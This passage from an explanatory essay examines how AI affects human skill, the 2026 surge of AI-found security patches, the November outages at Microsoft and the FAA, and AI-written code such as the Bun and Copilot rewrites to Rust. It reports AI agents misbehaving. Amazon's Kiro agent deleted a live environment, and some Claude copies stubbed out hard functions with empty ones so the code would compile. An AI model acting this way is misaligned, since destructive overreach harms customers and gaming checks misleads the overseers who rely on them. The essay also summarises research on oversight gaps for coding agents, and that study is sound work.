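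Newer studies mostly agree. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and that they asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers inferred AI use from patterns in how users practiced. The pattern they linked to AI was associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those who reached elite contests that ban AI. The researchers think these contests select people who use AI to supplement practice rather than replace it.

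None of this establishes that a whole profession is losing its skills. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and the data companies collect on AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't record what they learn.

### Following a tool that is wrong

A person can keep a skill and still fail to use it because a machine has already given an answer. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

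Experience helped, but it fell far short of solving the problem. The radiologists could see the same images either way, so the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong cannot come from skills that had faded over years. The remedies differ too. More practice at reading mammograms might help a little, but a radiologist who records an opinion before seeing the AI's has no suggestion to follow. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm in ordinary clinics, because users would soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong so often. A very accurate tool's mistakes may be harder to guard against, because they are rare and follow a long run of good advice.

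### Intellectual debt and cognitive debt

Sometimes nobody understood the system to begin with. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain says people take on "intellectual debt" when they adopt answers that work without knowing why. Medicine has long relied on such answers. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that its mechanism is unknown. Zittrain calls this a debt because people benefit now but may suffer later, when the answer fails and no theory explains where or why. Machine learning produces far more of these answers, in many more fields.

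Zittrain worried most about what happens when such systems interact. One of his examples is a biology book that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, and the other seller's software set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million. Michael Eisen, a biologist, worked out the two rules by watching the prices for a few days, which he could do because each rule was a single multiplication. If both programs had been opaque, he might have seen only that the price was absurd.

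Intellectual debt is sometimes worth taking on. Doctors can test whether a drug is safe and effective without knowing how it works, and people would die if doctors refused to prescribe any drug they couldn't explain. The debt is most dangerous when conditions change after testing, or when the unexplained parts affect one another.

Even when every part of a system has an explanation, one person may be unable to keep all the explanations in mind. David Woods, who studies how people cope with complex systems, observed that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it falls rapidly. Engineers dealing with an outage therefore have to piece together several partial and outdated models. Woods's observation comes from experience, and nobody has measured how fast accuracy falls. A team can still manage a complex system, such as an airliner that no single engineer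 fully understands, if somebody understands each part and somebody understands how the parts connect.

Some software teams may be losing their shared understanding of what they build. In February 2026 the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey wrote about "cognitive debt", the gap that opens when software grows faster than the team's shared understanding of it. She contrasted it with technical debt, shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Her example was a team of students who had been building a product quickly. By the seventh or eighth week they could not make even simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had designed the product as they had or how its parts were meant to fit together.

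Storey drew on Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that a program exists partly as a theory in its programmers' minds of what it does and how it can change. On this view, a team can have tidy code that passes every test and still be unable to change it safely. One student team is weak evidence, and many teams had the same problem before AI. But writing code by hand forces at least one person to think through each part, so a team that delegates the writing to AI has to find another way to make sure someone does.

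### When does a lost skill matter?

A tool may improve people's performance enough to outweigh some loss of skill. The colonoscopy figures allow a rough test. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that AI adds 8.1 points when it is on, and that the habit of using it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a whole then benefit if the AI is on for more than 43% of examinations.

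That may be too generous. If the doctors in those trials had also been using AI with other patients, their unassisted results might already have been 6 points lower than before AI. The true gain would then be only 2.1 points, and the AI would have to be on for at least 74% of examinations to match the results from before AI. On either estimate, a clinic that uses AI for nearly every patient gets better results than it did before, but one that uses it only occasionally may not.

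A similar calculation shows that the harm Bainbridge describes has a limit. Suppose an automated system hands over to its operators 100 times a year, and they mishandle 1% of the handovers, each time causing an accident. That makes one accident a year. Better automation then cuts the handovers to 50, and the operators become less skilled because they get less practice. Accidents increase only if they now mishandle more than 2% of the handovers. If the automation improves until it hands over once a year, the operators could fail every time and there would still be only one accident a year.

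This reply assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the remaining handovers are no harder or more harmful than the earlier ones. Engineers tend to automate the easy cases first, so the handovers that remain may be the worst. Many handovers can also happen at once, as when the CrowdStrike update disabled millions of computers and organisations around the world needed their manual fallbacks on the same morning.

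Practice can preserve skills, but it has to resemble the emergency. Casner and colleagues tested pilots and found that those who practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airlines' regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. They suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults. Both Flight 447 co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the six months before the flight, but it did not include the many messages they faced over the Atlantic.

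Losing a skill also matters less when the work can wait. If the AI fails during a routine colonoscopy, the clinic can usually book another appointment, but a crew at 35,000 feet has to keep flying. Being able to wait doesn't solve the problems of over-trust and lost understanding, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion does harm while the tool is running normally, and the people in charge may need to change a system long before it breaks down.

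## Does AI find software flaws faster than they can be safely fixed?

People often have to change software that works well because somebody has found a security flaw in it, which is a latent defect that an attacker can trigger on purpose. In 2026 AI made these flaws much easier to find, and organisations had to repair them quickly. Several American officials blamed the hurried repairs for a run of outages in November.

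### From flaw to patch to outage

A patch is a change to existing software that repairs a fault. For a security flaw, the process usually goes like this:

1. A researcher, an AI model or an employee finds the flaw and reports it to whoever maintains the software.
2. The maintainer writes a patch, tests it, releases it and publishes a short description of the flaw.
3. Attackers compare the new version with the old one, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who has not installed the patch.
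4. Organisations install the patch, after testing it with their own systems if they have time.

Releasing a patch makes the flaw more dangerous for anyone who is slow to install it. In November 2026, Google warned that attackers were using AI to scan software updates, identify the flaws those updates fixed and build attacks without human help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

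Installing a patch is risky because it may change something other programs rely on, prevent the computer from restarting, or introduce a new latent defect. Testing catches some of these problems, but attackers can exploit the original flaw during testing.

Sometimes there is almost no time to test a fix. React2Shell, a flaw in popular software for building websites, let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. It became public in December 2025, and The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) describes attempts to exploit it within hours, so anyone who waited for a full round of tests was taking a serious risk. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for weaknesses, found 77,664 vulnerable addresses on 5 December and 28,964 two days later, a drop of more than 60% as operators fixed or disconnected their systems.

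A patch can also fail to fix the flaw. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking competition. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, but attackers apparently found a way around it. They targeted about 100 organisations in one weekend later that month, according to BusinessLIVE's *Microsoft blames Chinese hackers for exploiting security flaw* (2025), and Microsoft had to release further patches. The company had more than a month to prepare the first patch, so haste is not the only reason patches fail.

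Suppose a week of tests would cut the chance of a patch causing an outage from 1% to 0.2%, and a break-in would cost ten times as much as an outage. Testing is then worth the delay only if the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw that week is below 0.08%. The chance was surely much higher for React2Shell. It is probably much lower for most flaws, because nobody is known to have exploited them, which is why security teams try to rank flaws by urgency. But if AI lets attackers build a working attack from almost every patch, waiting will become riskier for ordinary flaws too.

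### The flood of patches in 2026

*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Business Times, 2026) takes its main counts from two security firms. Qualys found that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 and knew of 1,363, or about 1.4%, that attackers had exploited. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

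These totals do not separate the flaws that AI found from the rest, but the security specialists who spoke to Reuters credited AI with much of the increase. Anne Neuberger, an investor who worked on cybersecurity in the Biden White House, said AI was helping companies find ten times as many flaws.

Microsoft's monthly total shows that a large company can fix many flaws in a month, but its customers then have to install the patches. A source at one major bank told Reuters that the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches and still had a lot to do.

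A surge in discoveries could eventually make software safer, because the flaws being found already existed. If one repair in ten introduces a new flaw, 1,200 repairs leave 1,080 fewer flaws. Fixing the 120 new flaws, and any that those fixes introduce, takes only about 133 more repairs. On these assumptions, the surge creates a large but temporary increase in work. The increase would not be temporary if new code, including code written by AI, added flaws faster than people removed them.

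A temporary burst of patches can still cause many outages. If each patch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, 60 patches would carry a risk of about 0.6%, and 1,200 a risk of about 11%. The increase for any one organisation would be smaller, because organisations use only some of Microsoft's products and Microsoft bundles many repairs into one update. The calculation also assumes that people test each patch as carefully as before. Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of a firm that tests companies' defences, told Reuters that emergency patches often reach important systems within hours, without full testing.

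### Microsoft's outage

The longest of the November outages began with a fix to the gateway servers of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of email and office services. These servers pass each incoming connection on to a service such as Outlook or Teams. Microsoft began installing the fix, which was made specially for them, in July 2026. The fix spread gradually over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

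The fix contained a latent defect that could cause lock contention, in which many tasks wait for something that only one can use at a time. The problem was worse on newer machines, whose processors have more cores and can run more tasks at once. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft had tested the fix under heavy load mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. That probably seemed cautious, since weaker machines normally have trouble first.

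IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describe Microsoft's final report, published on 20 November. Times below are in Universal Time.

- **12 November, 1:07.** A routing problem in the eastern United States caused errors in Teams. An automatic system moved Teams traffic to a gateway that also served Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
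- **16:20.** North American traffic was near its daily peak, and nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Together with the extra Teams traffic, this triggered the defect, and servers stopped responding.
- **19:20.** Engineers worked out that they were not dealing with a surge in demand. Too many servers were missing.
- **13 November, 7:20.** Engineers reversed the July change on part of the gateway.
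- **14 November, 4:15.** Microsoft declared the incident over.

Microsoft's preliminary account attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated issue from the day before, but in its final report Microsoft said it had taken the servers out of service for a routine rollout of new software. By that account, the outage involved both an old update that contained the defect and a new one whose rollout reduced the spare capacity that might have kept the defect from appearing. Microsoft says the reduction would not have caused an outage by itself.

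A safeguard then spread the failure. When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic system sends its users to a healthy one. This happens often and normally prevents interruptions, but this time the extra traffic triggered the same defect in the next server. If traffic is spread evenly, losing 14% of servers raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%, and losing 80% raises it to five times the normal level. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive.

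The gateway's boundaries between groups of servers and between regions should have contained the damage. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* notes that the preliminary account blamed their failure on "a separate issue" without describing it. According to the final report, traffic moved to other regions once North America ran out of capacity, and the problem spread with it.

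Automated recovery failed as well, because its designers had not planned for so many servers to stop at once. Servers that came back were immediately swamped by waiting traffic and stopped again, much as AWS's systems had struggled to restart a year earlier. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update, and each server needed five steps:

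1. Take it out of service.
2. Restart it.
3. Install the update.
4. Restart it again.
5. Put it back into service.

Engineers also had trouble working out what was wrong. During the outage, Microsoft first suspected heavy demand and then the component that processes the servers' automatic health checks, according to Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026). An internal memo described a "fog of war", with more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats and diagnostic data scattered across several tracking systems. This fits David Woods's observation that engineers in an outage have to assemble several partial models of the system.

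Exchange Online was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations in Britain, where some health workers went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion. The outage also disabled other safeguards, including a tool that checks links for danger and one that stops confidential data from leaking, so customers who had bought both email and protection from Microsoft lost some of both at once.

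Some defences worked. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could switch to another gateway and recovered earlier, though Exchange Online could not. Messages waited in queues, and Microsoft extended the time it would keep trying to deliver them from 24 to 48 hours. Microsoft says no business email was permanently lost.

### What Microsoft added

Microsoft responded with an internal campaign called Code Red and set a target of ending future incidents within an hour. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists plans for smaller failure zones, separate sections of gateway capacity and a change in how Teams traffic moves when something fails. The company also plans to improve load shedding, in which servers refuse some requests so they can handle the rest.

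Most of these changes would loosen the tight coupling that Perrow warned about, so they address the problem better than adding more backup servers with the same defect. But they will also add rules about when traffic may cross from one section to another, and those rules can be wrong.

Microsoft also plans to use AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks by themselves, to help engineers interpret data about the system's health. This could help because people were slow to put the data together in November. But if engineers cannot easily check how the agents reached a diagnosis, they will have to decide during an emergency whether to trust it.

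Microsoft also wants to release urgent security fixes faster, which could make things worse. CNA's *Exclusive-Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* quotes a memo by Jason Henderson, who runs the core Microsoft 365 services. One urgent fix had recently taken five to six days to reach every server, and he wanted the most urgent security repairs to go from detection to safe worldwide use in an hour. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed how much damage a bad file can do when it reaches customers that fast. But a slow release would not have prevented Microsoft's outage, because the July fix had already been everywhere for months. Better tests on powerful machines might have prevented it, but they would be harder to fit into an hour.

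Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published the preliminary account, later told colleagues that the component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". This suggests that small failures had come to seem normal and that the company had missed chances to improve the component before a large failure.

Microsoft denies that AI or a cyberattack caused the outage, and its final report describes a mechanism that could have caused it without either. But Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*, a rewritten Associated Press story, points out that Microsoft has not explained what the July fix was for. It may have closed a security flaw, perhaps one found by AI, or it may have been unrelated to security.

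### The FAA's ground stop

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped takeoffs nationwide. The stop lasted more than four hours and was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that the FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day.

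The FAA was replacing old copper telephone lines with fibre-optic ones, along with the routers that direct data over them. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and failed. He returned on 13 November. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the explanation that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave to Congress on 1 December:

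1. The new fibre line had a fault, which the technician did not know about.
2. The fault made the connection unstable, so the router could not configure itself properly.
3. The technician forced the installation through.
4. This set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

The older equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). At times the trouble affected both the main lines and the backups, which makes it a common-cause failure. The flood of connection attempts reached the rest of the network through the backup line in Arkansas, which was meant to keep the site connected if the main line failed.

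L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre, and asked the router's manufacturer to change its software. Bedford had emphasised the contractor's installation, based on a preliminary analysis that the FAA was still evaluating. The two accounts could both be true, since a faulty line may have exposed the incompatibility.

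The FAA first responded by disabling parts of the system. It blocked the El Dorado site and a second site in Texas, where another new router had malfunctioned, and turned off broadcasting on about 60 new routers. The ground stop was a useful fallback because planes that have not taken off can wait while technicians work.

The longer-term response was to request much more technology. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy nearly doubled his request for modernising the system, to $50 billion, on top of the $12.5 billion that Congress had approved the year before. President Trump called the existing system "ancient", and Bedford said the agency was late in building the replacement network. Members of Congress from both parties support modernisation, but some complained that the two-page request lacked important details.

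The accident supports both sides of this argument. The old equipment could not handle the flood, which is a reason to replace it, but the replacement work caused the flood. L3Harris had told lawmakers that only 69 of the new routers were in operation. That is fewer than 2% of the more than 3,600 the FAA expects to convert. A network that mixes old and new equipment may be harder to predict than either alone, and it will stay mixed for years. Replacement could still make the system simpler eventually, if the agency removes the old equipment instead of keeping it as another backup.

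### The other outages

Companies and agencies said much less about the outages that followed. The table covers 12 to 17 November.

| Organisation | Stated cause | Was a security patch involved? | Did AI find the flaw? | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Defect in a July fix, exposed by extra traffic and reduced capacity | Unknown, because Microsoft has not given the fix's purpose | Unknown | Strong on the mechanism, though from the company's own report |
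| FAA, 13 November | Router installed on a faulty fibre line | None reported; this was an equipment upgrade | No sign of it | Fairly strong, but the FAA and its contractor disagree on the main cause |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Internal software bug | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: a brief company statement |
| United Airlines, 16 November | None given | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Trouble during scheduled maintenance | Yes, according to the Director of National Intelligence | Probably, if he is right | Moderate: an official's remark, which the agency's statement does not confirm |
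| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: a brief company statement |

The NSA's outage is the only one with a direct link to AI. In October, researchers used AI to help find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and urged organisations to update it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected after that update. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance on an internal network for classified messages. Both statements could be true, since agencies often install patches during maintenance, but Clayton gave few details and nobody outside government can check them.

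### Pressure to patch, or coincidence?

Clayton blamed the outages more generally on organisations patching and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, put more of the blame on AI. He argued that it finds flaws in so many systems so quickly that companies and agencies have to patch them at once, which strains systems not built for that pace. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said patching was causing short-term disruption.

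The explanation is plausible, and the patch counts and the NSA case give it some support, but it fits the two best-documented outages poorly. Microsoft's defect had been in place since July, and a gradual release had not revealed it. The FAA's technician was installing a router for a modernisation programme, and had waited three weeks after his first attempt. Both outages follow the cycle, but neither shows that AI caused it. In each, a fix or upgrade introduced a new fault, a safeguard helped spread it, and people responded by planning more technology.

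Clayton also told a House committee that there was no sign the outages were related. Both of his claims could be true, because many organisations can make separate mistakes under the same pressure. But T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, thought a common cause very unlikely but would not rule it out.

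Whether six outages in a week are improbable depends on how common such outages are. If they happen independently at an average of one a week, there is about a 3% chance that at least one week in a year will have six or more. At two a week, the chance is about 58%. There is no agreed definition of a major outage, so the true rate could be either. Reporters also look harder for outages after a big one. Coverage that week included sign-in problems at the hotel chain Marriott, which would probably have received little attention in a quieter month.

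Old infrastructure is another explanation, and it overlaps with the others. Clayton said that as computer systems become faster and more capable, equipment that was already old ages much more quickly. This describes the FAA fairly well, but not Microsoft, where the newest and most powerful servers were affected most.

Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, was more troubled by the official reassurances. He asked how companies could rule out an attack before they knew what had caused an outage. Microsoft and the FAA have since published enough to show that an attack was unlikely in their cases. For the other outages, the public still has little evidence beyond the organisations' own statements.

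Even if patches did cause several of the outages, patching more slowly might be a mistake. Neuberger accepted that some patches cause problems when organisations install them in large numbers, but she argued that AI helps defenders more than attackers. The React2Shell attacks show that organisations that wait to patch can be attacked in the meantime. To find out whether organisations are patching too fast, researchers would need to know how much more or less often emergency patches cause outages than ordinary updates do, and how often attackers get in before a tested patch arrives. The public accounts of November's outages give neither figure.

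## Does AI that writes and repairs software make systems harder to understand?

AI now writes much of the software that organisations have to patch. At Google it generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its products in May 2026, up from the low single digits in February 2025. Both companies measured these shares themselves, and both sell AI coding tools.

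These figures measure who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that, according to Google DeepMind in October 2026, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Steering might mean working closely with the AI or just typing a sentence of instructions, and the 88% figure doesn't show how many people read the result.

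Reading all the code written with AI would be hard. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2024. A developer who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' changes would need 40 hours a week to read eight times as many.

Some managers also push for more AI use. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* cites internal Meta documents that set a goal of having AI agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by late 2025. A target like this rewards engineers for using AI whether or not it improves the code.

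### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how AI coding tools affect code. It studied 806 projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. All of them had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, most between August 2024 and March 2025.

Projects that try a new tool may already be growing quickly, so comparing them with average projects would be misleading. The researchers therefore chose 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had been similarly active over the previous six months, and compared how the two groups changed. If, for example, the adopters' code became 50% more complex and the other projects' code 10% more complex, the researchers would attribute the difference to Cursor.

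| Measure | Average change linked to Cursor | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added each month | +29% | No, the gain disappeared after two months |
| Number of changes submitted | No clear change | A rise in the first two months only |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% | Yes |
| Complexity score | +42% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated code | No clear change | |

The complexity score estimates how hard the whole project is for a person to follow. It goes up as a project grows, and in the first month the adopters added three to five times as much code as expected. When the researchers adjusted for the amount of code, the rise in warnings disappeared and the rise in complexity shrank from 42% to about 9%. So Cursor made code slightly more complex for its size. That 9% matters most to someone reading a single file, while someone who has to understand the whole project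 is more affected by the 42%.

He and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which fast coding produces complex code, which slows later work. Their own figures suggest the cycle is weak, because complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain in speed, and it rose by less than 50%. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Slower work also produces less new code, which should limit complexity unless developers respond by giving AI even more of the work.

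The researchers can't tell how much each project used Cursor, because they identified adopters by a settings file, which proves only that somebody tried it. But warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited that file wrote at least 80% of the changes, as one would expect if Cursor was the cause. A bigger problem is that coding agents have improved a lot since early 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones. They also may not apply to companies that review code more strictly than volunteers do. The complexity score was also designed for code written by people.

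### Reviewing one change at a time

He and colleagues also cite a study by Watanabe and others, in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 proposed changes generated by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A project can still get harder to understand even if every change to it is acceptable. Suppose each of 100 changes makes a program 0.5% more complex. Reviewers would have little reason to reject any one of them, but together they would make the program about 65% more complex.

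AI-written patches can make software harder to understand when they work around old code instead of removing it, as in the patches Ebrahimi and colleagues found. The reviewer sees a working repair, but the next developer has to understand two paths through the program instead of one.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) found a similar gap in the rules that AI companies have published for their own coding agents. The paper pieced together a typical company's controls from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. These documents describe the review of individual code changes in some detail, but they name no one who checks the combined effect of many changes on security policies, and they don't establish whether reviewers have enough time for the volume of changes. The paper stresses that companies may have people doing these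 jobs without saying so publicly, so the gap may be in the documents rather than in practice.

### Agents that repair software

An engineer responding to an outage reads alerts, error logs, performance measurements and a list of recent changes, then forms a theory and tries a repair. An AI repair agent can work from the same records. The damage it can do depends mainly on what people allow it to change. If it can only read them, it can suggest a cause and leave the repair to an engineer. If it can also write code, it can prepare a patch for somebody to approve. With full access, it can restart servers, reverse an update or delete part of a live system.

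The developers of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, let an agent write patches but not approve them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a tool that constantly feeds automatically generated input to the parts of Bun that read code and other files. The tool passes any bug it finds to Claude, which reproduces it and writes a patch for a person to review. About 100 billion runs had led to around 15 patches, so people had time to read each one carefully.

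In the arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed, agents can run pre-approved commands but usually need a person's permission for anything else. This saves engineers from approving hundreds of harmless commands, but a command that is harmless on a test machine can be disastrous on one that customers are using. If an agent has to wait for approval during an outage, the outage lasts longer, which gives engineers a reason to approve more commands in advance.

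### Amazon's outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system customers were using. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites four people familiar with the matter who told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage. Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* identifies the affected service as AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region of mainland China.

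Amazon blamed user error and called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that the company's AI tools received the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. The Decoder quotes a senior employee who knew of at least two outages in which engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem without intervening, and who called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the second outage had not affected a customer-facing service.

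The two accounts agree that the agent chose a destructive repair and that badly set permissions let it go ahead. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system, but it is more useful to ask whether an engineer who knew customers were using it would have done so. Amazon's full review of the outage is internal, so outsiders can't tell what information Kiro had about the system or what the engineer had asked it to do.

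Amazon then required a colleague's review for access to live systems. This was probably a good safeguard against this failure, because anyone shown a plan to delete a live system would question it. It would help less with a repair that took a colleague an hour to understand. The outage is therefore better evidence about permissions than about opaque software. It was also far smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025, which began with ordinary automation.

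### Bun's move to Rust

Because AI can write code quickly, developers can also replace software that they would otherwise keep patching. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in Zig, a programming language in which developers have to specify when the program releases memory. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if it releases the same memory twice, it can crash. Bun's developers kept finding these mistakes and fixing them one by one. Rust, another language, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler (the tool that turns code into a working program) catches many of the remaining mistakes before the program can run.

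Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner thought that rewriting them by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they could not improve or repair anything else, so it would never have happened. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he published the following account himself:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude wrote them up as a guide.
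2. He tested the method on three of the 1,448 files.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the rest. For each piece, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes.
4. The copies fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests.
5. Sumner merged the new version once it had passed all of Bun's tests, which make more than a million individual checks.

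The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and it needed supervision. Within two minutes of starting the full translation, copies of Claude were interfering with each other's unsaved work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, some copies replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Each time, he changed the instructions rather than repairing the code by hand.

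The new version fixed 128 bugs. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609. The rewrite also broke at least 19 things that had worked before, all of which the developers have since fixed. In one case, a necessary step ended up inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the feature worked for developers but failed for some users. In another, Claude left a temporary number in the code, which cut the limit on stored long filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The lower limit made it easier to trigger an old counting mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig version, and real projects ran into it.

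Comparing 128 with 19 does not show that the rewrite was a clear success, because some bugs matter far more than others and the 19 are only those that people had found by July. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) objects that Bun's developers could have removed many bugs from the Zig version by spending more time on them, and that some of the improvements in speed and file size did not depend on Rust. Kelley created Zig, so he has a stake in the comparison too.

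Kelley's best argument is that Sumner relied on tests to show that the new code worked, even though the same tests had missed the bugs that made him want to leave Zig. The 19 regressions support this argument, because the new version had passed every test before Sumner merged it. Still, the new version of Bun has held up in serious use. Claude Code switched to it in June, and Willison (2026) found it in his own copy.

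### GitHub's Copilot agent

GitHub replaced the software that runs its Copilot coding agent more gradually. Toub (2026), who led the project, described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. In about 14.5 weeks, coding agents wrote most of more than 800,000 lines of Rust to replace code in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) put the AI bill at roughly $120,000. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new software ran three to six times faster in its standard form.

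GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", but Jovanović points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programs. Even so, no human read all the code. To keep up with the agents, one person would have had to read about 11,000 lines every working day.

Sumner replaced everything at once, because running old and new code side by side would have required temporary connecting code that somebody would later have to remove. GitHub replaced its code in 128 batches and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Users could find faults in one part before the next changed, but the developers had to maintain code in two languages for more than three months. The FAA's half-converted network shows how mixing old and new systems can go wrong.

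### Is the new code simpler?

Neither project tried to make its program do less. Sumner deliberately kept Bun's design the same. The new Rust version has about 780,000 lines, more than the Zig version had, although the Zig count leaves out comments and the Rust count may include them.

It did become simpler in one important way. In the Zig version, a memory error could be almost anywhere. In the Rust version, the compiler checks most of the code for these errors, and developers have to mark any section where they turn some of the checks off. Those sections make up about 4% of the code, so a developer looking for a memory error can start there and worry less about memory in the rest of the program. The compiler is an added safeguard that reduces how much people have to keep track of, which Perrow's critics would recognise as an alternative to adding backups.

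The rewrite also removed the old code. Most of the fixes in this cycle add another layer to the existing system, but a rewrite can remove years of patches along with the code they patched. In that respect, it is closer to replacing the piston engine with the jet than to adding another valve. A faithful translation may keep the patches, as the filename bug showed, but the developers can then clean them up.

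AI could make deleting code as easy as replacing it. An agent can search a large program for code that nothing uses, remove it and run the tests, and a person can restore it if something breaks. But AI also makes it easier to add features, and users usually ask for those. Complexity rose in projects that adopted Cursor, even though their developers could have used it to simplify the code.

### Who understands it?

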